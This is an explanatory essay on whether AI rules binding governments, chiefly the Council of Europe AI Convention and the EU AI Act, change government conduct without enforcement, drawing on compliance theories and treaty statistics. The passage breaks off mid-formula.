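# Does AI regulation change what governments do when it can hardly be enforced against them?

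## AI rules that bind governments, and what happens to a government that breaks them

Governments use AI to sort benefit claims, handle asylum applications, monitor borders and match faces against police databases. Since about 2019, rules have developed to govern these uses, including treaties, European Union legislation and orders that governments give to their own departments. Unlike most AI regulation, these rules bind public authorities, which often belong to the same state that would have to punish them for breaking the rules.

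Suppose a welfare office buys a system to estimate which applicants qualify for housing support. A law requires the office to work out whom the system might harm before using it, and to give rejected applicants enough information to contest the decision. The office is short of staff and does neither. A regulator could fine a company for this, but the welfare office may face no such penalty. The question is whether the law changes what the office does anyway.

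Enforcement here means a penalty imposed on a government for breaking a rule, such as a fine, a loss of funds or a sanction. Criticism may also change what a government does, sometimes more than a fine would, but it works differently. If it counted as enforcement, any rule that changed a government's behavior through criticism would be an enforced rule by definition.

AI rules put two duties on a state. The first limits the state's own use of AI, as in the welfare office's case. The second requires it to regulate everyone else by passing laws, appointing supervisors and acting against companies. A government can do well at one and badly at the other, for example by policing companies strictly while letting its own border guards use AI without restriction.

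### A treaty: the Council of Europe Convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, whose full title continues "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law", is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Under Article 3, a state that joins must apply the Convention to its own public authorities and to private firms acting for them (Council of Europe, 2024). For all other private firms, it must only "address risks and impacts", and it may choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to companies directly, while Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures".

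The Convention is stricter with governments than with companies, which is perhaps surprising because governments wrote it. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis of the published drafts, Stoyanova (2025) finds that negotiators gradually lowered the level of protection, notably by deciding to cover private companies only indirectly.

The duties are broad. States must have measures to keep public uses of AI consistent with human rights and to secure transparency, oversight, accountability, equality and privacy. Where a system can significantly affect human rights, Article 14 calls for documentation, enough information for the people affected to contest a decision, and a way for them to complain to an authority. Article 16 requires states to keep assessing risks and, "where appropriate", to test systems before first use. Each state must also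 consider whether to ban some uses or place a moratorium on them.

How much the Convention requires depends heavily on phrases like "where appropriate". The committee that first studied the idea proposed a framework convention, which sets out principles and leaves states wide discretion, as one option among others. Stoyanova lists three advantages that the committee's study saw in this form: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to bind themselves, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. She does not conclude that the duties are therefore weak, because the Convention requires consistency with human rights law, and its abstract principles can become more specific as that law develops. A court could read the text this way, but the Convention has no court of its own.

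The AI Convention has a Conference of the Parties, a meeting of representatives of the member governments. Each government must report to it within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the treaty. The Conference discusses problems and may make recommendations. The Explanatory Report that accompanies the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) describes these recommendations as not legally binding, though governments should take them into account in good faith. If two states disagree about whether one of them has broken the Convention, Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement through negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. The treaty contains no fines or suspensions for breach. The closest thing to a sanction is in Article 23, which lets the Conference restrict the participation of a state that has lost its Council of Europe membership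 over a serious violation of the organisation's founding statute, but breaking the AI Convention does not trigger it. A government can also leave the treaty on about three months' notice.

Two things could still help hold governments to the AI Convention. First, Article 26 obliges each state to set up or designate an independent body to oversee compliance, with adequate powers and resources. Under the Explanatory Report, this body may sit inside the government if it is functionally independent. Second, the Council of Europe's members already answer to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears individual complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. That court commonly draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets its own, as Stoyanova points out, so a breach of the AI Convention might still come before a judge through a complaint under the 1950 treaty.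 Canada and Japan, which have signed the AI Convention from outside Europe, are not subject to that court.

### Supranational law: the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, applies directly in all 27 member states. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, adds transparency rules for some others and leaves the rest largely unregulated. It covers public bodies mainly as "deployers", the Act's term for those who use an AI system under their own authority.

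Some of the bans target the state, including the ban on most police use of real-time facial recognition in public places. The high-risk list covers much of government use of AI, including policing, migration control and decisions on public benefits. For a system on that list, the welfare office would have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs. It would also have to check that the system is registered in an EU database, and could not use it otherwise. Before first use, the office would have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, which most private companies do not have to do.

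The Act does have penalties, and large ones. In the amended text, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 99*, fines for a banned practice run up to €35 million or, for a business, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Breaches of most other duties, including those of deployers, can cost up to €15 million or 3%. Then comes paragraph 8, under which each member state makes its own rules on "to what extent" authorities may fine public bodies at all. The paragraph sets no minimum. One state could expose its police to the full €35 million, and its neighbour could set a ceiling so low that no police chief would notice it. (The EU's own institutions are an exception: Article 100 of the Act sets fines for them, up to €1.5 million for a banned practice.)

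Even a full-size fine affects a public body differently from a company. A company's fine comes out of its owners' profits, but a fine on a ministry may only move money from one public account to another, leaving taxpayers, who did nothing wrong, to cover the gap. The fine can still hurt a department with a tight budget or a minister who has to explain it to parliament.

The rules also need a regulator to enforce them. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that national "market surveillance authorities" check systems after they reach the market, request documents and impose fines, and that states may have a separate authority for law enforcement. Each state had to designate its authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. In March 2026 the European Commission's list of contact points covered eight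 of the 27 states. Some states may have appointed an authority that was not yet on the list, so it is not a reliable count of working regulators. But the duty was simple and had a clear deadline, and seven months later most states had not visibly met it. Because these authorities also supervise public bodies, a state that neglects this duty also weakens the limits on its own use of AI.

Under ordinary EU law, the Commission can also sue a member state before the Court of Justice for failing to apply the Act, and the Court can fine a state that ignores its judgment. No other AI rule discussed here has an equivalent means of enforcement. The process is slow, though, and it depends on the Commission's willingness to bring a case.

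### A government's orders to itself

Governments also write AI rules for their own departments, without any treaty or outside body. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to assess a system's impact before using it. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, sets requirements for high-impact AI, meaning AI that is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Its current memorandum, M-25-21, dates from April 2025 and replaced one that the previous administration had issued a year earlier. The bodies that write such rules, enforce them and might break them all belong to the same executive, and the body that wrote a rule can change it whenever it likes.

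### What national security and defence take out of reach

The Convention and the AI Act both exempt the activities that governments guard most closely, but their exemptions differ in scope.

Under Article 3(2) of the Convention, a state need not apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". It must still conduct them in line with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for its democratic institutions. Matters of national defence fall outside the Convention. The drafters took the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from all the organisation's work, so it is not specific to AI.

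*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a critique on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls the Convention's national security clause a blanket exemption. That description fits intelligence services rather well, because the government itself decides when its national security is at stake and the Convention gives nobody the power to overrule it. The description goes too far for policing. Under the Explanatory Report, the Convention covers ordinary law enforcement, including work against threats to public security, so long as national security interests are not at stake. It also covers "dual use" systems to the extent that a state intends them for purposes other than national security.

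Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A camera network that serves both counter-terrorism officers and detectives investigating burglaries therefore stays under the Act. But the Act sets no conditions on the systems it excludes, whereas the Convention at least repeats that international law continues to apply.

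Together, the exclusions cover military targeting, most intelligence analysis and any surveillance that a government can plausibly label as security work. Governments would be least willing to give up these uses, so excluding them makes both instruments easier to obey. A government's good record under either one would therefore show little about how its army and secret services use AI.

### What is in force in December 2026

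The Convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). There were 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June, according to a second Council of Europe (2026) notice. On 23 October, the entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still listed 21 signatories, one ratification and no date of entry into force.

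In August 2025, Werner (2024) updated *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* to announce that the treaty had enough ratifications and would take effect on 1 November 2025, listing the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified it. The official records contradict this. The United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified the treaty, and France is not listed under its own name.

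The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU has ratified it but is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five, and four more are needed. Even if the fifth came on 10 December 2026, the waiting period in Article 30 means the treaty would not enter into force until 1 April 2027. The first national reports would not be due until spring 2029, so direct evidence of how the treaty affects governments is years away.

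The AI Act has been law since 2024, but legislators have postponed the parts that matter most to public administration. The amendment that postponed them, known as the Digital Omnibus (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Part of the AI Act | Date in the 2024 text | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
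| New bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including law enforcement uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review and AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by a Slovenian regulator, both describe the postponement. The welfare office has about another year, and possibly longer, before the high-risk duties apply to it. Under the 2024 wording, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 111*, high-risk systems intended for public authorities and already in use have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The EU's own large databases have until 31 December 2030, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, although the bans apply to them in the meantime. Public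 authorities must therefore make their older systems comply eventually, while private firms' existing systems are exempt from the high-risk rules unless someone significantly changes their design.

Market surveillance authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that, in practice, enforcement can begin only where a member state has set up its authority.

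### Perfect compliance with no effect

Compliance with a rule is different from the rule's effectiveness. Compliance means doing what the rule requires, for whatever reason. Effectiveness is the difference between what a government does and what it would have done without the rule.

A law can change what a government does more than another law does, even if fewer ministries comply with it. Suppose a country requires its ten ministries to publish a list of the AI systems they use, when all ten already do so and mean to continue. All ten comply, but the law has had no effect. A neighbouring country passes the same law when none of its ten ministries publishes a list. A year later four do, and none of them would have done so without the law. Only 40 percent comply, but the law has changed what four ministries do.

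The Council of Europe Convention is written so that a state with good existing law could join, change nothing and comply in full. Most of its duties require a state to "adopt or maintain" measures, and the Explanatory Report confirms that relying on laws that predate the treaty may be as sufficient as passing new ones. The report adds that no provision is meant to create new human rights obligations.

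The EU plans to implement the Convention exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law. The decision approving the EU's signature, which Stoyanova quotes, provides for this, and the proposed decision on ratification, on EU Monitor, uses the same wording.

In principle, the Convention could still matter later by stopping governments from weakening laws they already have, but the first test of this was discouraging. Less than two months after ratifying the Convention, the EU adopted the amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, a large part of the law it had promised to use to implement the treaty. This broke no treaty obligation, because the Convention was not yet in force.

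Anyone can check whether a ministry has published its list, but it is harder to measure whether the law made a difference. Researchers can't observe what the ministry would have done without the law, so they have to compare its conduct with something else, such as its own conduct before the law or that of a similar country that never adopted one. If the country that adopted the law was already more inclined to publish, the comparison will overstate the law's effect.

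## Why a government might obey a rule that nobody can force on it

International lawyers and political scientists have studied this problem for decades, because no police force has ever enforced treaties. Most agree that states usually keep their treaties. Even some leading realists, who think that states act on power and interest rather than law, would admit this, as the political scientist Beth Simmons noted in a 1998 review of the theories. Scholars disagree about why states comply, and the reason matters for AI rules. If governments comply because they intend to, a welfare office that skips its impact assessment needs more staff and clearer instructions. If they comply because most rules ask little of them, a rule that seriously limited a police force would fail unless the government faced some consequence for breaking it.

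### The managerial account

According to the managerial account, states mostly intend to comply, and they fail because rules are unclear, because they lack capacity or because change takes time. The American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes gave the account its best-known form, first in an article, *On Compliance* (1993), and then in a book, *The New Sovereignty* (1995). In the article, they adopt a general tendency to comply as a working assumption and explain why they find it plausible. They argue that nobody could prove it, because any count would have to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

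Chayes and Chayes explain compliance partly by how bureaucracies work. Officials have no time to reconsider whether each obligation is worth keeping, and they rely on standing rules. Once a treaty becomes one of those rules, officials follow it by default, and anyone who wants to break it openly has to win over colleagues. Chayes and Chayes add that a state need not join a treaty that goes against its interests, and that years of negotiation can change what a government takes its interests to be. They also think that governments feel bound by law, much as people do. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system when no treaty forbade it, the United States would have answered with some limited countermove, but building the same system in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty would have put the whole relationship at risk.

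The argument from bureaucratic routine applies well to AI, since filling in an assessment form is something agencies do by habit. The argument from negotiation applies poorly, because the diplomats who negotiate a treaty on AI may never have met the police commanders and welfare managers who will have to follow it.

Chayes and Chayes trace most failures to comply with treaties to three causes, one of which is ambiguity. Treaty language often allows several honest readings, and states take advantage of this. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union barred deliberate concealment that would hinder verification, yet the United States put opaque shelters over its missile silos during construction. The AI Convention's duty to test systems "where appropriate" leaves at least as much room for interpretation.

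Governments also break rules because they lack the capacity to comply. Chayes and Chayes point out that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but that carrying out a required action takes money and expertise. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully met their duty to report their annual consumption of those chemicals. A group of experts found that the rest were mostly developing countries that could not report fully without technical help. Similarly, a government can blame a lack of staff when its welfare office has not assessed an AI system, but it can hardly do so when its police use a system that the law bans.

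The third cause is time. The ozone treaty of 1985 required little beyond cooperation on research and policy. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required a 50 percent cut in the main chemicals by 2000, and by 1990 the members had agreed to phase them out completely. A weak first treaty may therefore lead to a strong one, as supporters of a framework convention on AI would hope. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties is harder to interpret, because an observer cannot tell from the delay alone whether agencies need more time or governments prefer not to be bound yet.

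Chayes and Chayes concede that some states join human rights treaties to please an audience at home or abroad, with little intention of carrying them out. But they think such treaties start a process that slowly brings conduct closer to the stated ideals. The Council of Europe's AI Convention is a human rights treaty, so the assumption that states intend to comply is weakest for treaties of its kind.

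They propose a remedy for each cause. Better procedures for settling disputes address unclear rules, money and technical help address lack of capacity, and transparency gradually brings national policy into line with the agreed standard. In practice these remedies merge into what they call jawboning, in which other members ask a suspected violator to explain itself and answer its excuses one by one, leaving it to choose between conforming and open defiance.

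One example is a radar that the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of the national territory. For years the Soviet government maintained that the radar tracked objects in space, but it eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. The United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty over it, but did tie the issue to progress on future arms agreements. The Soviet Union therefore stood to lose something it wanted, so persuasion was not the only pressure on it. The AI Convention's Conference of the Parties could question governments in much the same way, but it would have nothing comparable to withhold.

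Chayes and Chayes think treaties can survive about as much noncompliance as American highways, where, they observe, traffic runs perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit and the police are comfortable with it. That is reasonable for ozone treaties, because the damage depends on total emissions. It is less reassuring for rules that protect individuals, because an asylum seeker whom an untested system has wrongly rejected is still harmed even if the country's average compliance is good.

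### The enforcement account

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high and punishment is rare, but argue that this doesn't show punishment is unnecessary.

They imagine a school board member who wants to justify cuts to music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. The players make few mistakes in either place, so she concludes that rehearsals do not matter. But an orchestra that practices less will choose easier music. Governments also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break. Their good record of compliance may show only that they chose treaties that were easy to obey.

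Compliance also depends on a rule's depth, meaning how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done without the rule. On the enforcement account, states comply easily with shallow rules but obey deep ones only if breaking them brings punishment. The same rule can be deeper for some states than for others. The AI Convention's duty to "adopt or maintain" safeguards, for example, is shallow for a country that already has them and could be deep for one that does not.

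Downs and colleagues support this with examples of admired treaties that required little. SALT II, an American-Soviet treaty to limit strategic weapons, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, which Chayes and Chayes treat as a model. By contrast, as trade rules became more demanding, enforcement became stronger. Under the old system either party to a dispute could block a ruling, while under the World Trade Organization retaliation goes ahead unless the members unanimously reject it.

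The two sides explain one case differently. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and tankers routinely ignored it. Governments then required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water that the ship pumps overboard. Nearly all the new tankers complied. Chayes and Chayes credit a rule that was easy to monitor and a shift in political support. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Both explanations are probably right, since inspectors could detain a ship only because the violation was easy to see. But the threat of detention worked against shipping companies, and it can't be used against a government ministry.

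The evidence from Downs and colleagues has gaps. Trade and European integration are only two cases, and states that wanted deeper rules for other reasons might also have wanted stronger enforcement. Downs and colleagues also admit that some arms treaties at the end of the Cold War cut arsenals deeply without much enforcement. They reply that these treaties may be shallower than they look, because the Soviet system that would otherwise have kept the weapons was collapsing. That is plausible for the treaties of 1990 and 1991, but less so for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which came four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. If a treaty always counts as shallower when a government's aims change, it is hard to find any deep rule that survived without enforcement.

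They also make the larger concession that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for international cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They still think enforcement matters, because policymakers know far better how to design a penalty than how to change what other governments want.

### How much punishment a demanding rule needs

Downs and colleagues also illustrate the argument with a mathematical model in which two states start with tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more by raising its own while the other complied, so only the prospect of a trade war keeps them to the deal. If the states discount the future at 5 percent, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives when cheating leads to two periods of high tariffs. Larger cuts need longer trade wars, and no threat can sustain a cut of more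 than 37.19 percent, even a threat never to cooperate again.

A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows where the difficulty comes from. Let R be what a state gets each year when everyone keeps the rule, T what it gets in a year when it cheats and the others do not, and P what it gets each year once cooperation has broken down. Let q be the chance that the others detect the cheating, and n the number of years for which they then stop cooperating. The discount factor δ measures how much the state cares about the future: if δ is 0.9, a payoff next year is worth 90 percent of the same payoff now. The state keeps the rule if

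T − R ≤ q × (R − P) × (δ + δ² + ... + δⁿ)

The left side is the immediate gain from cheating. The right side is the expected loss, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the discounted sum of yearly losses from broken cooperation over the punishment years.

Suppose q = 0.6 and δ = 0.9. A shallow rule has R = 3, P = 2 and T = 3.5, so cheating gains 0.5. A deep rule has R = 6, P = 2 and T = 12, so cheating gains 6.

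| Years of punishment | Expected cost of breaking the shallow rule (gain 0.5) | Expected cost of breaking the deep rule (gain 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 4.10 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 5.85 |
| 4 | 1.86 | 7.43 |

One year of punishment is enough to protect the shallow rule. The deep rule needs four years, and three fall just short. It needs longer punishment even though it is worth twice as much to a state that keeps it, because the yearly loss from a breakdown is four times as large as under the shallow rule, but the temptation to cheat is twelve times as large.

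In this model, transparency can replace a good deal of punishment. If the chance of detection rises from 0.6 to 0.9, two years of punishment are enough to protect the deep rule instead of four, because the expected loss after two years is then 6.16. But if nobody punishes violations (n = 0), the expected loss is zero however likely detection is, so publishing a violation changes nothing.

For AI rules, the model's most serious omission is that there may be no punishment. A state that raises tariffs hurts its trading partner, and the partner can hurt it back. If one member of the AI Convention lets its police scan faces without safeguards, the people in that country suffer, and the other members lose almost nothing. They could retaliate in kind only by dropping safeguards for their own residents. *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), a post on the blog Opinio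 Juris, raises the same difficulty, that reciprocity and retaliation do little to explain why states would keep the treaty that created the court.

The model also treats a state as a single decision-maker, an assumption Downs and colleagues themselves reject. They argue that political leaders expect to need an occasional violation when a powerful lobby demands it, so they deliberately agree on penalties too weak to prevent one. Under Article 99(8) of the AI Act, each government decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, which fits that description rather well.

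Third, the model leaves out incapacity. It does not distinguish a state that lacks the staff to comply from one that cheats, though punishing the former would be pointless. Finally, payoffs in the model never change, so a government that wants to use predictive policing in the first year wants it just as much in the tenth. Several theorists think that living under a rule can change what a government wants, or who inside the country has the power to object.

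### Reputation

The explanation from reputation still assumes that states calculate their interests, but it does not require anyone to organise a punishment. In *Reputation and International Law* (2008), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman argues that states with a record of complying with international law can make credible promises, which help them to cooperate. Brewster, discussing Guzman's book, describes law in this theory as the way states put up their reputation as collateral. Other governments need not sacrifice anything when a state breaks its word. They only have to be warier the next time it offers a deal.

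For AI, the theory depends on which promises other states care about. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argued that a state has several reputations. A government could neglect its duties to benefit claimants and still be an excellent trade partner. According to *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, a law journal article, scholars usually measure the harm from a bad reputation by the future treaties a state is shut out of. A country seems unlikely to lose a fisheries agreement because its housing office failed to assess an algorithm.

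The article proposes that a violation can also harm a state by marking it as a threat to the security of others. That might discipline a state that used AI recklessly in war or espionage. However, because of their exemptions for defence and national security, the AI Convention and the AI Act apply least to the uses most likely to alarm foreign governments.

Human rights treaties are a problem for the theory in general. *Rational Choice, Reputation, and Human Rights Treaties*, a review of Guzman's book in the *Michigan Law Review*, concludes that a broader idea of reputation is needed to explain why states join such treaties at all. A government may want other governments to think it decent, whether or not they think it reliable.

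### Imitation

A government may obey a rule because it wants to look decent, which is close to what the legal scholars Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks mean by socialisation. Their *Socializing States* distinguishes three ways in which states influence one another. Material inducement, such as sanctions or aid, changes a state's incentives. Persuasion leads officials to believe that a rule is right. Acculturation works through mimicry, status and the discomfort of being different from other states. A government can adopt a policy because respectable governments have it, even if nobody has threatened it and nobody in the ministry is convinced.

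*How to Influence States* (2004) presented acculturation as a process separate from coercion and persuasion, and *International Law and State Socialization* (2005) argued against the common assumption that law must do one or the other to be effective. If this is right, a treaty without penalties can spread a practice simply by making it normal. A country that has no register of government algorithms might create one after its neighbours do, and its officials might struggle to say exactly why.

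A government can imitate the form of a policy and leave out the substance. *Incomplete Internalization and Compliance with Human Rights Law* (Goodman and Jinks, 2008) addresses the objection that acculturation might make non-compliance permanent in this way. It acknowledges that the growing evidence for acculturation includes persistent "decoupling", meaning a gap between formal commitments and actual practice. This could well happen with AI. Writing an ethics charter takes a few weeks, while changing how a fraud-detection unit picks its suspects means retraining staff and perhaps abandoning a contract.

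### Internalisation through legal process

Harold Hongju Koh, an American lawyer who has sued his government over its treatment of Haitian refugees and also served in it, puts more weight on lawyers and courts. In *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?*, Koh (1999) describes four ways conduct can relate to a rule, using English drivers as the example. One driver keeps left by coincidence. A second conforms when it is convenient but swerves to the right on an empty road in the Hebrides. A third complies to avoid a ticket or a crash. A fourth obeys, having made the rule part of how they think, and would keep left with nobody watching. Koh uses "compliance" only for the third driver, whereas in the usual sense all four comply whenever they are on the left.

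In Koh's view, "transnational legal process" moves a government from grudging conformity towards obedience. It starts with interaction, when somebody forces the government to engage with a rule, for instance by suing it. The next stage is interpretation, when a court or other body decides what the rule requires in that case. The last is internalisation, when the result enters domestic law and official routine. In Hakimi's summary, states get into the habit of complying because people inside and outside government keep invoking the rule.

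For example, a rejected welfare applicant might ask a judge why nobody assessed the welfare office's AI system. The judge would order an assessment, and the ministry's lawyers would add the requirement to the standard contract for buying software. A few years later, new staff would complete these assessments without having heard of the case.

Koh admits that the process works only sporadically and that its failures, such as Cambodia, Bosnia and Rwanda, are easier to see than its successes. This makes the theory difficult to refute, since a government that still breaks a rule after twenty years may not have finished internalising it. The theory becomes testable if it predicts that repeated disputes will leave more of the rule in ordinary procedure than before, and that the change will last after the litigation ends.

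### Pressure from inside the country

Simmons moved the argument further into domestic politics in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), which argued that human rights treaties matter mainly because people use them against their own governments. Residents have a strong interest in objecting to mistreatment by their government that other states have little reason to punish.

She identified three ways a treaty can influence a government. It puts subjects on the agenda that politicians might never have raised, because the government must decide whether to ratify and parliament has to debate the text. It helps litigation by giving claimants a legal argument they would otherwise lack, at least where national courts accept treaties as law and judges are independent. It also encourages mobilisation, or public campaigning, by making people aware that they have a right and improving their chances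 of winning it.

The third channel involves a calculation like the one in the enforcement account, but citizens make it. People campaign when the value of success multiplied by its probability justifies the effort and risk. In a secure democracy the probability may be high, but people already enjoy most of the rights in question. Under a harsh dictatorship they would gain a great deal but have almost no chance of success. Simmons therefore expected treaties to matter most in countries between these extremes, and she tested this statistically.

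Citizens of a stable democracy could still have plenty to gain from AI rules, because a country may have had free speech for generations and still have no settled protection against a faulty benefits algorithm. But they have to know that there is something to complain about, and harm from software can be harder to notice than a police beating. A woman whose application for housing support fails may see only a letter, with no hint that software ranked her. Rules that require governments to notify people or publish an AI register may therefore matter mainly because they give others information they can act on.

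The political scientist Dai has studied how domestic pressure can hold governments to international agreements that contain no enforcement provisions. That pressure depends on courts, journalists, campaigners or legislators who are free to act, and a government that intends to ignore a rule on surveillance may weaken them first.

### Rules that a state makes for itself

Nearly all of this theory was developed for treaties, while many AI rules for governments are domestic. *Law for States* (Goldsmith and Levinson, 2009) argues that we shouldn't expect domestic rules to bind the state itself more firmly than treaties do, even though a country has courts and police. Constitutional law, like international law, has no authority above the state to compel obedience. Courts are part of the government and control neither its money nor its soldiers. If a president defied a judgment, only other officials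 who chose to obey the judge could stop the president.

Goldsmith and Levinson show that theorists of constitutional law and theorists of treaties have reached many of the same explanations for why governments obey, usually without noticing the overlap. Sceptics can say that a constitution, like a shallow treaty, often forbids what powerful people did not want to do anyway. The United States Supreme Court has seldom stood for long against a determined national majority, and its resistance to the New Deal, President Roosevelt's economic programme, provoked a backlash that nearly destroyed it. Yet popular presidents leave office after two terms, and populous states accept having no more senators than small ones. One reason may be reciprocity, since a party that silences its opponents could later be in opposition itself. Another may be that people come to regard the constitution as legitimate.

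James Madison, one of the main designers of the US constitution, feared that written rights would be mere "parchment barriers", so he wanted to give each branch of government a motive to resist the others. By that reasoning, whether an AI rule is domestic or international matters less than whether anyone with power benefits from upholding it. An order from the White House budget office to federal agencies is stronger than a treaty in one way, because the office also influences their budgets, and weaker in another, because the president can cancel it. Thomas Hobbes, whom Goldsmith and Levinson quote, thought that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound". An auditor who reports to parliament, or an opposition party looking for a scandal, may do more to make a government follow such an order than its official status does.

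Goldsmith and Levinson take no position on how well either kind of law works, and they allow that treaties may do worse because countries differ from one another more than the groups within a country do. They treat ordinary statutes and administrative rules, which cover much of government AI, as an intermediate case, because it is clearer who can make and change such rules but there is still no enforcer above the state. Levinson's *Law for Leviathan* (2024) develops the argument at book length. The EU is another intermediate case, and the most important one for AI, because its Court of Justice stands outside the member states and can fine them.

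### What the accounts predict

A government that follows an easy AI rule gives almost no evidence about which account is right, because they all allow for it. The accounts predict different things when a rule asks a government to give up something useful, or when its agencies could comply but do not. Several accounts can also be true at once, for instance when a campaign group wins a court case and following the ruling then becomes routine.

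| Account | What a government told to limit its own AI should do | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|
| Managerial | Keep clear bans, but fall behind on vague or laborious duties such as impact assessments, and improve with guidance, staff and time | Well-staffed agencies break clear bans, or help brings no improvement |
| Enforcement | Keep rules that match existing practice, and break, delay or weaken rules that take away a valued use unless a breach brings a real cost | A government gives up a valued use with no penalty in prospect |
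| Reputation | Take most care where other states can see its conduct and want to rely on its promises | Foreign partners notice and object, and the government carries on regardless, at no cost to its later dealings |
| Socialisation | Adopt the same policies, registers and ethics boards as its peers, sometimes without changing practice | Adoption bears no relation to what peer governments do |
| Legal process | Resist at first, then absorb the rule through repeated disputes until officials follow it routinely | Repeated rulings leave procedures unchanged, or agencies relapse once the lawsuits stop |
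| Domestic mobilisation | Change course where people know about a system and courts, journalists, campaigners or legislators can act on it, and change little elsewhere | Conduct changes just as much where nobody inside the country can use the rule |

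## What statistical studies of treaties have found

The competing accounts of why governments obey rules make different predictions, and since about 2000 political scientists have tested some of these predictions with data on many countries. A typical study starts from a table in which each row is one country in one year, such as Peru in 1994. One column shows whether the country had ratified the treaty by then. Another scores its conduct, such as how widely its police torture detainees. Further columns, called controls, cover other things that might affect conduct, such as wealth, civil war and democracy. A regression then estimates the difference in scores between ratifiers and non-ratifiers with the same values for the controls.

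The estimate is uncertain. Researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large. A significant difference can still be too small to matter. If the difference is not significant, the treaty may have had no effect, or the data may have been too poor to show one.

### Countries that join were already different

Suppose 100 governments can join a treaty against a certain practice, and the treaty has no effect. Half of them are reformers, who use the practice in 20 percent of years, and the other half use it in 80 percent. Forty of the reformers join, along with ten of the others. Members then use the practice in 32 percent of years and non-members in 68 percent. A researcher might wrongly credit the treaty with this gap of 36 percentage points, an error called the selection effect. Statistical controls remove it only if the data record which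 governments are reformers.

The best-known dispute over the problem concerns Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). States that accept it promise to let their residents pay foreigners for imports and other everyday transactions. A government that runs short of foreign currency may want to restrict such payments. The IMF does not directly reward states for accepting Article VIII or punish them for refusing.

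Simmons studied up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26 percent of the years in her data, and the others did so in 76 percent. After controlling for trade shocks, currency reserves, growth and similar conditions, she estimated in 2000 that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. She attributed this to reputation, since a government that broke a formal promise would lose credibility with markets.

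In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) used the same data to look at what countries did before they signed. Over the four years before signature, the share of these countries with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent, largely because the IMF usually urged a country to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions. Even long before signing, countries that eventually signed had used restrictions less than countries that never signed.

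Von Stein tried to remove causes that no column measures, such as a government's belief in open markets. Her model estimates two decisions together:

joins the treaty if: a + (measured causes of joining) + μ > 0

restricts payments if: b + (measured causes of restricting) + ε > 0

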